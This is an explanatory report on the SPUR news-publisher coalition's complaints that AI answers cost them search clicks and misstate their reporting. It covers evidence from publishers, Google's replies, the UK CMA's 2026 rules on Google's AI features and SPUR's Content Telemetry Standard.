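# Lost clicks and misreported news: the evidence behind two complaints of the SPUR publishers about AI answers

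## What SPUR's founders said, and how AI answers use news

The Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR, is a non-profit group of news organisations that wants common standards for how AI companies obtain, use and pay for journalism. Five British organisations launched it on 26 February 2026: the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, including the New York Times and the Economist (The Straits Times, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*, 2026). In November the owner of the Daily Mail took a seat on the board (Owen, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*, 2026).

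News publishers make two complaints about AI products that answer questions in prose. They say the answers satisfy readers who would otherwise have visited their sites, and that the answers misstate their reporting. Either complaint could be true without the other, and they need different evidence. SPUR's founders did not argue either one in the letter that announced the coalition.

### The launch and the open letter

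The idea was at least eight months old when SPUR launched. In June 2025 Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, told a London media conference that a "kind of NATO for news" would help the industry. He said publishers were all spending more each year "in just trying to hold stuff back", so they might as well work together. Anna Bateson of the Guardian and Anna Jones of the Telegraph spoke at the same event. Tobitt (2026) recalled the remark when reporting the launch in *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*, and the nickname remained in use.

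Slade, Bateson and Jones signed the open letter with Tim Davie, then director-general of the BBC, and David Rhodes, executive chairman of Sky News. They addressed it to "fellow leaders in global media" and invited them to join. InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* has the full text.

SPUR's stated grievance is scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The five executives wrote that their reporting and archives had become "foundational training material" for AI systems, "scraped, copied and reused with no common standards to enable permission or payment". They said this weakens the economic model that supports journalism. The harm they describe is unpaid use, which a publisher could suffer without losing any visitors.

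Two other sentences in the letter are closer to the complaints about AI answers. Near the top, the executives wrote that AI is reshaping how content is "created, distributed, discovered and monetised". That could include falling search traffic, but they did not say in which direction things were changing or by how much. Further down, they warned that a "lack of transparency about how AI answers are created" risks eroding public trust in the news and in the technologies people use to reach it. This warning is about opacity, and an opaque answer can still be accurate. The word "accuracy" occurs once in the letter, in a passage about the publishers' own standards. The letter contains no figures and no mention of falling click-through or misreporting.

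SPUR's remit follows from the complaint about unpaid use. The coalition does not license its members' work collectively and will not set prices, though Tobitt reported that it would form a view on pricing structures, such as whether an AI company should pay each time it copies a page or each time it produces an answer. SPUR's *Frequently asked questions* add that members keep full autonomy over their own deals. The Guardian and the Financial Times already had agreements with both Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while the BBC and the Telegraph had none. Slade announced the Google agreement, a set of AI pilot projects, on 11 February, fifteen days before SPUR's launch, and praised the company for "being prepared to listen and act", according to PPC Land's *Google says letting publishers skip AI Overviews is a huge engineering challenge* (2026). In October SPUR introduced a technical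 standard that asks AI companies to track when they retrieve, cite and use news, as Granger (2026) explained in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*.

### What the founders said elsewhere

The BBC had complained about misreporting long before SPUR existed. In June 2025 it wrote to Aravind Srinivas, the head of Perplexity, an American company whose chatbot searches the web and answers in prose. It demanded that Perplexity stop using BBC content, delete what it held and propose compensation. Alongside the copyright claim, the BBC cited its own research from earlier that year, in which four chatbots had summarised news inaccurately. It said such output was "injuring the BBC's reputation with audiences", including the people who fund it. Perplexity replied that the BBC would do anything to preserve "Google's illegal monopoly" and, the BBC reported, did not comment further,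 leaving the charge of inaccuracy unanswered. In January 2025, after the BBC complained, Apple had suspended a feature that generated false headlines for BBC News notifications.

The founders have said less on the record about lost visits. The closest thing to a formal statement is in Guardian Media Group's early 2026 submission to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator. The company asked for separate controls over each use of its content because each "will have a different substitutional effect and therefore a different value". Substitution here means that people read the AI answer instead of the article, which is the complaint about lost clicks. In its own submission, the BBC also asked for control over the use of its content in Google's AI search features, and for fair payment.

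Yet Bateson said after the launch that the Guardian had "not seen declines in audience" of the kind that other publishers described. She was answering a question about traffic lost to AI summaries in the Masters of Scale interview *The Guardian’s secret weapon against media’s collapse*. She credited loyal readers who come directly to the site, and thought search might work differently for hard news than for lifestyle articles, but she did expect deep disruption. When asked about the motive for SPUR, she talked about whether publishers or technology companies would write the standards for a licensing market.

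Jonathan Levy, managing director and executive editor of Sky News, similarly said in April 2026 that search had never been the main way Sky found its audience, so "maybe the impact of this has been less for us". He thought AI summaries had affected breaking news less than other text, but had "no doubt" that a big impact was coming (Tobitt, 2026, *Why Sky News is moving beyond ‘commoditised’ breaking news*). Rhodes told Ponsford at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon that "keyword search is dying" and that its economics had never been that great for publishers like Sky (*Keyword search dying, video search is future says Sky News boss*).

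Three weeks before the launch, *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’* (Tobitt, 2026) counted the Telegraph's leaders in search engine optimisation (SEO), the craft of making pages rank well, among those who thought talk of "Google zero" was overdone. The phrase refers to a future with no search traffic. In May, Harry Clarkson-Bennett, a former SEO director at the Telegraph, and Jessie Willms, SEO editor at the Guardian's US edition, both attributed only part of the decline in search traffic to AI, according to Sitebulb's *Is AI Killing Publisher Search Traffic?* (2026).

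In speeches in early 2026, Slade discussed issues close to both complaints. He warned of "synthetic authority" and argued that human judgement would set journalism apart as machine-made text multiplied. He also wanted deals to include a "Big Red Button" that would let a publisher halt access. News Media Coalition's *why human judgement is Primary Source Journalism’s decisive asset* is the source for both phrases, but its description of intermediaries that "summarise, remix or replace" reporting is the trade group's own, not Slade's.

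None of these remarks is good evidence about traffic, because a chief executive on a business podcast has reason to reassure the advertisers listening, and a company writing to a regulator has reason to emphasize harm. Still, it is a little surprising that so few of the founders claimed to have lost much by the time they launched SPUR.

Journalists supplied some of what the letter lacked. The Financial Times' own report, which appeared in The Irish Times as *UK media groups unite to tackle AI 'scraping' of journalism*, placed the launch in the context of a government report on AI and copyright due by 18 March. Sky News's report, carried by Manx Radio, described the move as a response to scraping. City AM's *UK media giants join forces to curb AI's use of their journalism* added evidence about clicks. It cited research by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, on which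 outlets chatbots cite and on how Google's AI summaries affect clicks. Users shown a summary were "almost half as likely" to click through to a news site. IPPR had campaigned on the same findings and, in *Revealed*, urged the CMA to stop Google from using publishers' work for free. A reader of City AM that day could easily have thought that the founders had made a case about clicks. None of these launch reports offered evidence on misreporting.

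A week later, a non-executive director of Guardian Media Group echoed the letter in CJR's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), describing the alliance as rivals resisting the "uncompensated excesses of AI".

### How a news report becomes part of an AI answer

The letter refers to training, while the two complaints about answers mostly concern grounding. Training sets the numbers inside an AI model by running it over enormous amounts of text, and fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training. Training stops at some date, so a model cannot have learned this morning's news from it. In grounding, software fetches current web pages when somebody asks a question and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them. The regulator's *Publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) describes grounding as "formulating and fact checking" responses. Perplexity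 says that it builds no foundation models (the large general models that others adapt) and so does not use websites for the first stage of training. Even if that is right, it does not answer the BBC's complaint about summaries, which arise from grounding.

Suppose the Telegraph reports that a water company plans to raise bills by 9 per cent in April if the regulator agrees. Later that day, a customer asks a search engine or a chatbot how much bills are going up. The companies that run these services differ in the details and disclose few of them, but the article gets into the answer roughly as follows.

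1. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, downloads the article. The publisher can ask crawlers to stay away by means of a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. If the Telegraph blocks the crawler and the AI company complies, the model can still answer from other sites' versions of the story, and the Telegraph loses the click anyway.
2. The search engine adds the page to its index, a vast catalogue of text, dates and links. An error can enter here if the paper corrects the figure at noon and the index still holds the morning's version.
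3. The customer types the question, and the search engine's software decides whether to show an AI summary. If it shows none, the customer sees links, as before. A chatbot makes a parallel decision about whether to search the web at all. When it answers from training alone, it has no retrieved page to link to, and the answer may be a year old.
4. The system retrieves pages that seem to fit the question, often after rewording it into several searches. It may pick last year's story, or another company's. A publisher whose page it passes over has little chance of a click from the answer.
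5. The software places the retrieved text, or extracts from it, in the model's input. This is the grounding step. An extract can include the 9 per cent and leave out the sentence about the regulator.
6. The model writes the answer. It may drop the condition, run two companies together, or add a detail from training that appears on none of the pages.
7. The system attaches citations. If it attaches the wrong one, the Telegraph appears as the source of something it never published.
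8. The product displays the answer, with links of greater or lesser prominence. The customer now has a number and, as CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) put it for AI search in general, "less reason to click through". Most of the lost clicks go missing here.

The last step also connects the two complaints. When a customer reads the answer without opening the article, the publisher loses a visit and the customer doesn't see that the rise depends on the regulator, which makes the mistake harder to catch.

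Google's position at the crawling step is unusual. SCiDA, an academic project on digital competition, told the CMA that publishers let Google's crawler in because Google Search would then link back to their sites, and that Google's AI features draw on the same content. The News Media Association, a UK trade body, called the result "compelled consent to crawling" in *Publisher Controls CR*, since a newspaper that blocks the crawler also disappears from search. Perplexity has no such hold over publishers. The BBC disallowed two of Perplexity's crawlers, and the dispute was over whether Perplexity obeyed. Srinivas had earlier denied that its crawlers ignored such instructions.

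How an answer appears depends heavily on the product. An AI Overview is a summary that Google puts on some results pages, usually above the links, which remain underneath. AI Mode, which Google brought to the UK in July 2025, is a conversational page where the answer replaces most of the list, so publishers depend largely on its citations for visits. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are separate products that never had a list of results. CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* makes the same distinction, treating AI Overviews and AI Mode as features of search and the Gemini assistant as a service outside it. Measurements of AI Overviews are therefore weak evidence about assistants. If an assistant does lose a publisher a visit, it is because the user asked the assistant instead of searching Google.

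### How to count a lost click

A referral is a visit to a publisher's site that begins with a click on another site, such as a search engine. The click-through rate is the share of times a link appears in which somebody clicks it, and the two are related by a simple product:

visits from search = number of times the links appear × click-through rate

Suppose a publisher's links appear 1,000 times a day and get 70 visits, a click-through rate of 7 per cent. If the rate falls to 4 per cent and nothing else changes, the publisher loses 30 visits. But if people also search more, so that the links appear 1,750 times, the publisher still gets 70 visits despite the lower rate. A publisher can also lose traffic at a steady rate if Google shows its links less often. Much of the disagreement between Google and publishers probably arises because one side quotes totals and the other quotes rates.

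A zero-click search is one after which the user opens no outside website. Studies count these searches in slightly different ways. They long predate AI, and someone checking tomorrow's weather or the spelling of a name may never have meant to visit a website. The relevant measure for the publishers' complaint is the difference between the zero-click share with an AI answer and the share the same searches would have had without one.

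### What a visit is worth

Publishers earn money most directly from advertising, when readers load pages and see adverts or follow a shopping link that pays commission. An appearance in Google's AI Overviews brings in neither advertising money nor commission. PPC Land reported that Gisele Navarro, managing editor of the air purifier review site HouseFresh, shared figures showing the site's visibility in AI Overviews rising while visits fell.

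Revenue at Reach, the large publisher of the Mirror and the Express, fell 4 per cent to £518.4 million in 2025, partly because traffic from Google Discover dropped by almost half in the second half of the year, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach ‘mixture of courtship and courts’*. Discover is a feed of suggested articles on smartphones. The fall shows that losing visits reduces revenue, but not that AI answers took the readers. Reach's profit rose 2 per cent.

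For papers that rely mainly on subscriptions, such as the Financial Times and the Telegraph, a visit from search is also a chance to sell one. Visitors who arrive for one story meet a paywall or a request to register, and a small fraction eventually pay. The Guardian, too, asks readers for money on its own pages, requesting support on its free website and payment in its app after a certain amount of use. Publishers also learn from visits what registered readers open, which helps them recommend other stories, time subscription offers and charge more for advertising. When readers get the news from a chatbot, most of that information goes to the chatbot's owner.

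The BBC's main income in Britain, by contrast, is the licence fee, an annual charge on households that watch live television or use its on-demand service, iPlayer. An extra visit to its UK news pages therefore earns it nothing directly. But Davie told MPs in September 2025 that the corporation has to "drive usage and justify a licence fee". The Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of the BBC* (2025) records that he put weekly use at over 80 per cent, acknowledged the loss of 300,000 paying households in the previous year, and called trust "utterly critical". A person who hears BBC reporting through an assistant may not think of it as using the BBC. If the assistant misreports a story and attributes it to the BBC, this damages the reputation that justifies the fee. This risk probably explains why, of the five founders, the BBC pressed the complaint about misreporting hardest. The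 BBC also has some commercial income at risk, including from a subscription on BBC.com in the United States, but Davie said that it had ruled out advertising as a way to reform the licence fee.

### The complaints as questions

Testing the complaint about lost visits means measuring whether, and by how much, people visit publishers' sites less when they see AI answers than the same people would have if they had seen only links. Before-and-after figures alone cannot show this, because rankings, reading habits and the news itself change over the same months. Publishers were also poorly placed to run the test themselves, because they could not withdraw pages from AI Overviews while keeping their ordinary place in search. The CMA's new rules give them that choice in the UK from 3 December 2026, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* (2026).

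In February 2026 Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, said the company's internal data showed no decrease in total referrals from search, PPC Land reported. He said the traffic was going to more varied sources. If so, a large newspaper could be losing visits from search even though the total has not fallen.

How often AI answers are found to misstate reporting depends on the unit counted and the standard applied. If an answer contains ten statements and one is wrong, the error rate is 10 per cent by statement and 100 per cent by answer. As an example of differing standards, the invented Telegraph article supports every word of the answer "the company plans to raise bills by 9 per cent in April". A checker looking for unsupported claims, meaning statements that the cited pages contradict or do not contain, would therefore pass it. A journalist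 looking for significant issues, meaning faults serious enough to mislead a reader, might well fail it for leaving out the regulator. Neither is mistaken, but their percentages are not directly comparable because they measure different things.

The BBC told Perplexity that the BBC's reputation was already being harmed, and supported this with research on what chatbots had written. Such research can show that faulty summaries exist, but it cannot show whether readers noticed the errors, or whether they blamed the BBC, the AI company, or nobody. A reader who misses an error may be misinformed without thinking any less of the BBC.

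## What publishers reported and what the UK regulator found

The best-known figures for lost clicks came from outside the group that founded SPUR. In 2025 the owner of the Daily Mail, an American trade body and a search analytics company each put forward a figure. These ranged from 10 per cent to 89 per cent, mainly because the three counted different things.

### The publishers' figures

DMG Media, the Mail's owner, gave the highest figure. It told the CMA in July 2025 that AI Overviews had cut the rate at which people clicked its links by as much as 89 per cent. This was the worst case, and the Mail's sites had not lost 89 per cent of their visitors, or even of their visitors from Google.

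MailOnline's typical figures were lower. In May 2025 Carly Steven, who ran search for the site, told a news industry congress that when MailOnline ranked first, about 13 per cent of desktop searches and 20 per cent of mobile searches led to a click on its link. With an AI Overview on the page, those rates fell to below 5 per cent and about 7 per cent, a drop of nearer two-thirds. Even that may overstate the summaries' effect. Google decides which searches get one, and it may choose more of those where people only want a date or a name and were already less likely to open an article.

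A publisher can describe the same loss of clicks with very different figures, all of them accurate. Suppose a publisher gets 100,000 clicks a week from Google, 10,000 of them from searches that later acquire an AI Overview. On the worst-hit topics, which used to supply 500 of those 10,000 clicks, it loses 89 per cent, or 445. On the other 9,500 it loses 40 per cent, or 3,800. The publisher can truthfully report a fall of "up to 89 per cent", a fall of 42 per cent where AI Overviews appear, or a fall of 4 per cent in all its clicks from Google, which is the most relevant figure for its finances.

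The headlines about losses of "up to 80 per cent" come from an analysis by Authoritas, a search analytics company. The analysis formed part of a complaint that campaigners and independent publishers made to the CMA in 2025. Authoritas estimated that a site that previously ranked first for a search could lose about 79 per cent of its traffic from that search if its link appeared below an AI Overview. The estimate covers only first-ranked links on results pages with an AI Overview. Google called the study inaccurate, saying that the searches were unrepresentative and that Authoritas had relied on outdated estimates of traffic to news sites. The first objection is fair if readers take 79 per cent as the loss across all searches, as some headlines encouraged them to do.

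Reach gave the BBC an example instead of a percentage. When the actress Sorcha Cusack left the BBC drama *Father Brown* in January 2025, the Mirror and the Express both covered it. Reach said the articles drew far fewer readers than it would have expected a year or even six months earlier, and it blamed an AI Overview that gave people the news on the results page. A summary is likely to replace a story like this, because most of what a casual reader wants fits in a sentence. But Reach was comparing the traffic with its own expectations, and interest in an actress's departure is hard to predict.

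Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American media companies, came closest to measuring what publishers lose. Nineteen of its members supplied data for eight weeks in May and June 2025. The median change in referrals from Google search, compared with the same weeks of 2024, was a fall of 10 per cent. The median fall was 7 per cent for news brands and 14 per cent for other publishers. The survey counted all visits from Google search, so it didn't single out the worst-hit queries. But nineteen companies is a small group, and the organisation was campaigning against Google's use of its members' work. A year-on-year comparison also reflects other changes, such as the presidential campaign that Americans were following in the early summer of 2024. Google had just launched AI Overviews in the United States at that time, so some searches in the 2024 weeks already showed them.

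A few months earlier, in early 2025, three media executives told Digiday that they had seen no change in their Google traffic from AI Overviews, and publishers' referrals from Google had risen overall during 2024. Google was showing the summaries more and more widely over this period, so the earlier and later reports may both be right.

Few figures from SPUR's own founders are public. The CMA quoted one publisher's internal projection that a hypothetical loss of all its unpaid search traffic would cost about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions, but it withheld the publisher's name.

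### Google's reply

Google made its fullest public reply in August 2025, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that total organic click volume had been "relatively stable year-over-year". She said people were searching more than ever and Google was still sending billions of clicks to websites every day. She added that the average quality of those clicks had improved, defining a quality click as one after which the user doesn't quickly go back to the results. She also said that traffic was shifting from some sites to others, and that people were increasingly choosing forums, videos and podcasts.

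She also dismissed the outside studies that reported dramatic declines, saying they tended to rely on flawed methods, isolated examples, or changes in traffic from before Google introduced its AI features. Nick Fox, the Google executive above her, had made the point about earlier traffic changes on a podcast in May 2025, according to PPC Land. Google later called the method of a Pew Research Center study flawed.

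"Isolated examples" describes the *Father Brown* story reasonably well, but it is a poor description of the Digital Content Next survey, which counted all the traffic its members received from Google search. Google's own claim was harder to check than any of those it criticised. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, noted that Reid gave no data or chart. It also questioned the baseline. AI Overviews had been running in the United States for over a year by then, so the previous August's figures already included searches that showed them.

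Average visit quality could also rise without any change in how readers behave. If AI Overviews mostly eliminate visits in which someone opens a page, reads one fact and leaves, the remaining visits will be longer on average. Google now calls the lost visits "bounce clicks", but a publisher that sells advertising may have earned something from each of them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* pointed out in June 2026 that publishers could not test the claim about quality, because Google's new reports showed how often their links appeared in AI features but not how often anybody clicked.

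Publishers track their traffic from Google in Search Console, a free tool that shows a site's impressions (the times its links appear) and clicks. When Google began counting AI Mode there in June 2025, it added the numbers to the general totals, and site owners could not separate them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* (2025). A newspaper that saw its clicks falling therefore could not tell how many readers, if any, AI Mode was sending it.

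In July 2026 Fox gave a new figure, saying that Google's AI features alone were sending billions of clicks to websites every week. Search Engine Journal pointed out that the figure came without a baseline, denominator or method. On its own, it can't show whether clicks rose or fell.

### What the CMA found

On 10 October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search, a legal finding that the company has substantial and entrenched market power. The designation allowed the CMA to set rules for how Google treats the businesses that depend on it. The CMA proposed the first such rule on 28 January 2026. Its evidence came partly from internal documents and companies' replies to formal requests for information, which trade bodies and journalists could not ask for.

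Google Search, including Discover, supplied 37 per cent of online referrals to news and press publishers, according to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026). The regulator calculated this from 13 responses and did not name the publishers. It also said that Google's share was larger than those of all other third-party sources combined. If so, at least a quarter of referrals did not come from third parties, presumably because readers went straight to a site or followed one of the publisher's own links. The CMA's "referrals" would then include visits that did not begin on someone else's website, and Google's share of the visits that did would be more than half.

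Google disputed the 37 per cent figure and the method behind it, and said that the CMA had therefore overestimated the benefits of intervening. In its June decision the CMA chose not to gather more evidence, reasoning that the benefits it had not quantified were larger than any exaggeration in those it had. That may be an adequate basis for a rule, but the figure is still an estimate from a small sample, and Google contests it. It also measures how much publishers depend on Google rather than how much traffic they have lost.

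Publishers had three ways to keep their work out of Google's AI products, and the CMA found that none gave them a sufficient choice.

- **Noindex** is an instruction in a web page that keeps it out of Google's index. The page then disappears from AI answers and from ordinary results as well.
- **Nosnippet** leaves the link in ordinary results but removes the short description beneath it. Google told the CMA that it does not use pages marked this way to create AI Overviews. The publisher pays for this with a bare link, which gives people less reason to click. In research that Google published in 2019, long before AI Overviews, showing less of publishers' content in roughly this manner reduced their traffic by 45 per cent.
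- **Google-Extended** is a setting in a site's robots.txt file. It withholds content from the training of future Gemini models and from grounding in products such as the Gemini assistant. It did not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, and publishers told the CMA that they were unsure what else it covered.

Google published the 2019 research during a dispute over European copyright law to show that publishers benefit when Google displays their text. Seven years later, the CMA used it as evidence that a publisher would lose too much by refusing to allow this.

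The regulator also said that Google did not tell publishers how often their work appeared in AI Overviews. Publishers could in principle have found out by running large numbers of searches automatically and recording the results, but Google's terms of service forbid this. Some publishers said that not knowing how readers used their content in AI features affected what they produced and their decisions about blocking.

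The consultation describes an internal randomised controlled trial in which Google showed AI Overviews to some users, chosen at random, and not to others, on searches that would trigger one. Publishers' sites received fewer clicks when the summary appeared. The CMA removed the percentage from the published version, along with a note on something the experiment did not take into account. It also removed the figure for the overall fall in clicks across all searches, though it attributed the size of that fall partly to AI Overviews appearing on only a minority of queries.

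Such a trial avoids the main weakness of the publishers' figures, because the two groups of searches differ only in whether people saw a summary. Google also had this evidence of a reduction while it was criticising other people's methods. Reid's claim may still have been true, since total clicks can hold steady if people search more. But her post did not mention that Google had tested the effect of AI Overviews on the same searches, and it is hard to see why Google would have kept a reassuring result private.

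### What the BBC, Financial Times and Guardian asked for

The BBC, the Financial Times and Guardian Media Group all responded to the consultation. In its decision, the CMA cites almost entirely requests from them, and no estimate of lost traffic. Several of the requests were for the data needed to make such an estimate, which helps explain why there is none.

All three wanted Google to report AI Overviews and AI Mode separately. Publishers who made this request argued that people use the two features differently and that the features send different numbers of visitors. The Guardian also asked for measurements that would let a publisher compare how AI features and traditional search affect its traffic, and it wanted to check for itself how valuable the resulting visits were. The BBC wanted to know how often Google's crawler fetched its pages, and why.

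The Financial Times had told the CMA, in reply to an earlier request for information, that it saw merit in being able to opt out if Google's design gave little attribution or no link back to the original article. This treats credit and clicks as parts of the same problem, since a publisher loses both when the link is missing. All three organisations asked the regulator to be more demanding or more specific about what counts as proper attribution. The Guardian wanted a way to tell Google why it was withholding content, and a process for correcting answers that credited its work wrongly.

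These responses show that the founders worried about wrong attribution, but not how often it happens. When the CMA recorded complaints of actual inaccuracies, it cited an anonymous respondent, notes from its own roundtables, and Corint Media, a German organisation that collects royalties for publishers and broadcasters.

### The decision of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed the rule, its first under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It runs until October 2030, PPC Land reported. Under CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, explain how it uses that content, supply detailed figures on how people engage with it in AI search features, take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately, and explain its approach to attribution.

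Google may not rank a publisher lower in ordinary results, or display its links differently, for using the controls to opt out. The CMA also added a clause to stop Google from retaliating in other countries. The duties cover what people in the UK see, wherever the publisher is based, because the regulator reasoned that if only British publishers could withdraw, their traffic might go to foreign rivals.

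The final rule was stronger than the January draft in some respects. The draft had left out fine-tuning, and publishers warned that Google could use it to get round an opt-out from grounding. Google replied that fine-tuning was unrelated to lost traffic and that restricting it might make search rankings worse. The CMA added fine-tuning to the final rule, though Google need not remove anything its models have already learned. The CMA also moved the control over individual pages into the binding text. Google had argued that this would require constantly re-crawling the web, but later accepted that it could build the control in nine months.

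Google must also label the visits it sends, so that a publisher can tell whether a reader came from an AI feature or an ordinary link. This could be the most useful requirement for testing Google's claims about the quality of these visits. A newspaper could then judge visits from AI Overviews by its own standards, such as whether those readers read further or subscribe more often.

The CMA also dropped its proposal that Google publish figures on the factual accuracy of its AI answers, which weakened the rule. Google said that the figures would reveal sensitive information to competitors and be of no use to publishers. The CMA accepted that requiring only Google to publish them would put the company at a disadvantage, and said it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of comparable services. This leaves open how accurate any of these services are. Google must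 still explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality, but it doesn't have to disclose the results. The decision therefore gives publishers official data about clicks but not about misreporting.

The CMA turned down most of the founders' other requests, or met them partway.

| Request | Founders the CMA cites | The CMA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode | BBC, Financial Times, Guardian | Combined figures are enough to make a choice |
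| Information on what Google crawls, and why | BBC | Not necessary for the rule's aim |
| Separate crawlers for search and for AI | BBC, Guardian | About as effective as controls, at a higher cost |
| A stricter standard for attribution | BBC, Financial Times, Guardian | "Clearly" and "accurately" added, but no set design |
| A process for correcting wrong attribution | Guardian | Too onerous for an index of billions of sites |
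| A ban on obtaining opted-out work from open-source datasets | Financial Times, Guardian | Anyone may use such datasets |
| An independent audit at the outset | Financial Times | Google's own plan and regular reports will do for now |

The decision does not require Google to pay anyone. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? had urged the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, and the CMA replied that it would bring forward further measures "if needed". In the meantime, it expects the right to withdraw to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations.

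How much an opt-out helps depends on whether publishers can realistically use it. Some told the regulator that AI Overviews are so prominent that nobody would dare to be absent from them. Cohen and Davies (2026) are sceptical in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, and their response to the CMA had recommended compulsory licensing instead. They pointed to the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, which gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their work or demand a fee, but Google's stronger bargaining position reportedly undermined it. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* objected that Google was releasing the data publishers needed to decide only bit by bit.

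If a newspaper opts out, Google can still write an AI Overview from other sites' reports, as with the Telegraph's water bills, and the Overview then has no link to that newspaper. Google would have a real problem if every publisher withdrew, but each publisher does better by staying in while the others leave.

### What had taken effect by December 2026

Google began testing a switch in Search Console on the day of the decision. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google said that sites using the switch receive no traffic or impressions from the AI features, and promised not to use the choice as a ranking signal. It made the switch available worldwide on 31 August.

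By November few publishers seemed to be using the opt-out. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*). He did not want to switch off a large part of the business without knowing how much traffic it brought in, and the data was due around Black Friday, a bad time to experiment. The Economist Group had not tested the control either. Publishers also disliked that they could not opt out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the summaries in Discover separately.

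Some publishers may have agreed not to opt out. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported in July that new deals with Google prevented publishers from opting out of AI indexing. The Guardian's and the Financial Times' agreements with Google may or may not contain this term.

The main duties came into force on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to provide the control over individual pages. A separate rule on fair ranking takes effect on 17 December and also bars Google from demoting sites for opting out, according to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*.

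Google released the click data to sites worldwide two days before the deadline. Site owners can now see clicks and click-through rates from AI features, with AI Overviews and AI Mode combined and Discover in a separate report. They can't see individual searches, which Google groups into topics for privacy. Google also explained in its documentation that week how its AI search picks pages, according to *Google Reveals AI Click Data & How It Picks Sources* (Southern, 2026).

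Google introduced the data by claiming that, among sites that appear in its AI search features every day, half have a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall. Schwartz (2026) quoted this new claim with some amusement in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. The claim implies that the other half do not have a higher rate. It also gives a hobbyist's site the same weight as the BBC's, so it is a poor guide to where most of the clicks go.

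The first outside checks were less favourable. On the day of the release, Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported on ten sites where AI Overviews and AI Mode together had a click-through rate less than half that of web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, examined several publishers' sites and also found that AI features usually had the lower rate. Links to every site appeared more often in AI features in the later of the two periods compared, but the click-through rate fell for most sites. The gap was widest in Discover, where AI features accounted for a large part of most publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks. Neither check used a representative sample, as Wilson-Beales acknowledges, and the ten sites could easily all come from the half that did worse in Google's data.

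It is also unclear which clicks the new report counts. An AI Overview sometimes contains a Top Stories box, the row of headlines that Google has long shown for news searches. Google's help pages don't say whether a click on one of those headlines counts as a click from an AI feature. If it does, some of the higher rates may come mostly from the headlines rather than the summary.

Even perfect counts would not settle the publishers' complaint, because the reports don't measure the clicks publishers say they lost. Comparing the click rate of AI features with that of Search overall can hide the loss. If AI Overviews draw readers away from the ordinary links beneath them, the overall rate falls too, and the AI features look better by comparison. Opting out is not a clean test either, because the summary stays on the page. A publisher that withdraws learns only how much its own link in the summary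 was worth. Wilson-Beales recommends treating the new click count as the traffic at stake in an opt-out, some of which might come back through ordinary results.

### SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard

In October 2026, SPUR introduced the publishers' own response to the missing data, the Content Telemetry Standard. Telemetry is the automatic recording and reporting of what a system does. The standard lists five stages at which an AI company would record its use of an article: retrieval, grounding, citing, display and engagement.

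The first four correspond to steps in an article's path into an AI answer, and engagement covers what the user does next, such as clicking the link.

Suppose an AI company sent the Telegraph such records for its article on water bills. They might show 1,000 retrievals, 400 answers that drew on the text, 150 that cited it, 120 that displayed the citation on a user's screen, and two clicks. Without them, the newspaper would see the two clicks in its traffic data and perhaps some of the retrievals in its server logs. It would not know that the article had informed 400 answers, or that 250 of them did not cite it.

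Google's new reports correspond roughly to the last two stages, since an impression is a display and a click is a form of engagement. They do not count answers that used an article without linking to it, which matter a great deal to SPUR because its main grievance is unpaid use. Charging for each copy of a page would require records of retrieval, and charging for each answer would require records of grounding. The CMA turned down the BBC's request for information about crawling, which is where the process begins.

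The standard would also apply to companies that the CMA's rule does not cover. The rule applies to Google, so OpenAI and Perplexity have no equivalent obligation, and it requires Google to report clicks only for the AI features within search. Microsoft does some of this voluntarily. It has reported citations in AI answers through its Bing Webmaster Tools since February 2026, Wilson-Beales notes.

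For the complaint about misreporting, the records could help show where an error came from, but not whether an answer was faithful to the article. If an answer attributes a false figure to the Telegraph and the system never retrieved the Telegraph's page, the system attached the wrong citation. If the page was in the model's input, the next step is to check whether the model misstated the figure or the newspaper got it wrong.

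All of this depends on AI companies adopting the standard, and SPUR cannot force them to. SPUR would also have to trust their records, because retrieval is the only one of the first three stages that a publisher can observe from outside. Abu-Fadel reported that David Buttle, SPUR's founder, thinks Google's strategy is to send publishers just enough traffic to keep them supplying its AI products without asking for anything else in return. If he is right, Google has little reason to disclose how many answers used an article without sending anyone to read it.

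## Traffic records and browsing panels

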